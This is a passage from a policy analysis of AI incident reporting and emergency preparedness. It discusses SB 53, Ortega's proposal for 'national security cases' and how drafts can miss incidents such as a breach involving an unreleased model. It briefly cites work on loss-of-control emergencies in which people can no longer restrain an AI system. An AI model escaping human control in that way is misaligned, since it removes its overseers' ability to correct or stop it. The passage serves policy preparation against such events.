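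Companies can also change a voluntary threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed safety framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder to hide a weakened framework but doesn't prevent developers from weakening it. Governments are looking for firmer limits. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting where diplomats and experts discussed enforceable "red lines", but such limits also need a body with the power to enforce them.

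### Drafts waiting for a policy window

Several plans for AI incidents existed well before the Hugging Face breach. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a national system that would combine mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports from others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) dealt with emergencies in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system.

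The government had also started work before OpenAI's admission. On 14 May, more than two months earlier, the federal standards institute, NIST, held a workshop on AI incidents with over 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). This preparation, along with existing cybersecurity guidance, may help explain how the agencies published detailed practices within about a week of the White House's demand for incident reports.

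*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers one of the more complete proposals. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have 24 hours to notify the government. Officials could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

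Ortega's definition partly solves the problem of drafts going out of date, because each new model comes with new claims, whereas a fixed list of dangerous abilities would need constant revision. But developers would write the claims themselves and could make them so vague that no event would clearly weaken them.

The draft also shows how quickly a plan can become outdated. It covers only models released to the public, although Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle cover internal use. The model behind the Hugging Face breach hadn't been released, so if Congress had responded to the breach by passing the draft unchanged after July, the law wouldn't have covered that breach.

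Drafters can look for such gaps by applying their text to every notable incident, as Gomez and colleagues did with their criteria. This would have revealed that the AI Kill Switch Act seemed to exclude tests and unreleased models. Even a draft that fails can save time, because legislators can amend a definition faster than they can write a whole bill.

### Which preparations suit which forecast

Incident and near-miss reporting makes sense whether governments respond to shocks, build policy gradually or often fail to act on warnings. After a shock, it helps investigators find the cause while people are still paying attention. Without one, it gives regulators and courts evidence from ordinary failures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate the evidence that later laws will need. Reporting is least useful if the first clear warning comes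 only weeks before a catastrophe, but even then it would help to learn about smaller failures sooner.

Threshold powers, which let officials act once a set threshold is crossed, also suit all three views. They matter most if shocks come too late, because officials don't have to wait for a new law. The threshold has to concern what a model can do or how developers control it, because a power that starts only after 50 deaths still requires officials to wait for a disaster.

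Aggregation rules could help both people who expect AI policy to build up gradually and those who expect sudden incidents to drive it. A rule that combines 300 complaints about a slow harm into one official report creates a dated event, which newspapers and legislators can respond to as they would to an incident. Tolerances for continuing harms can do the same. The case for both measures depends more on whether AI causes harm gradually than on what prompts governments to act.

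Policy proposals differ in how much they depend on a shock. A reporting bill can pass with or without a scandal, so its sponsors don't have to predict whether one will happen. An emergency treaty that governments would sign only during a crisis is useful only if a crisis comes in time and leads them to cooperate. A main proposal held back for a crisis depends on the same conditions.
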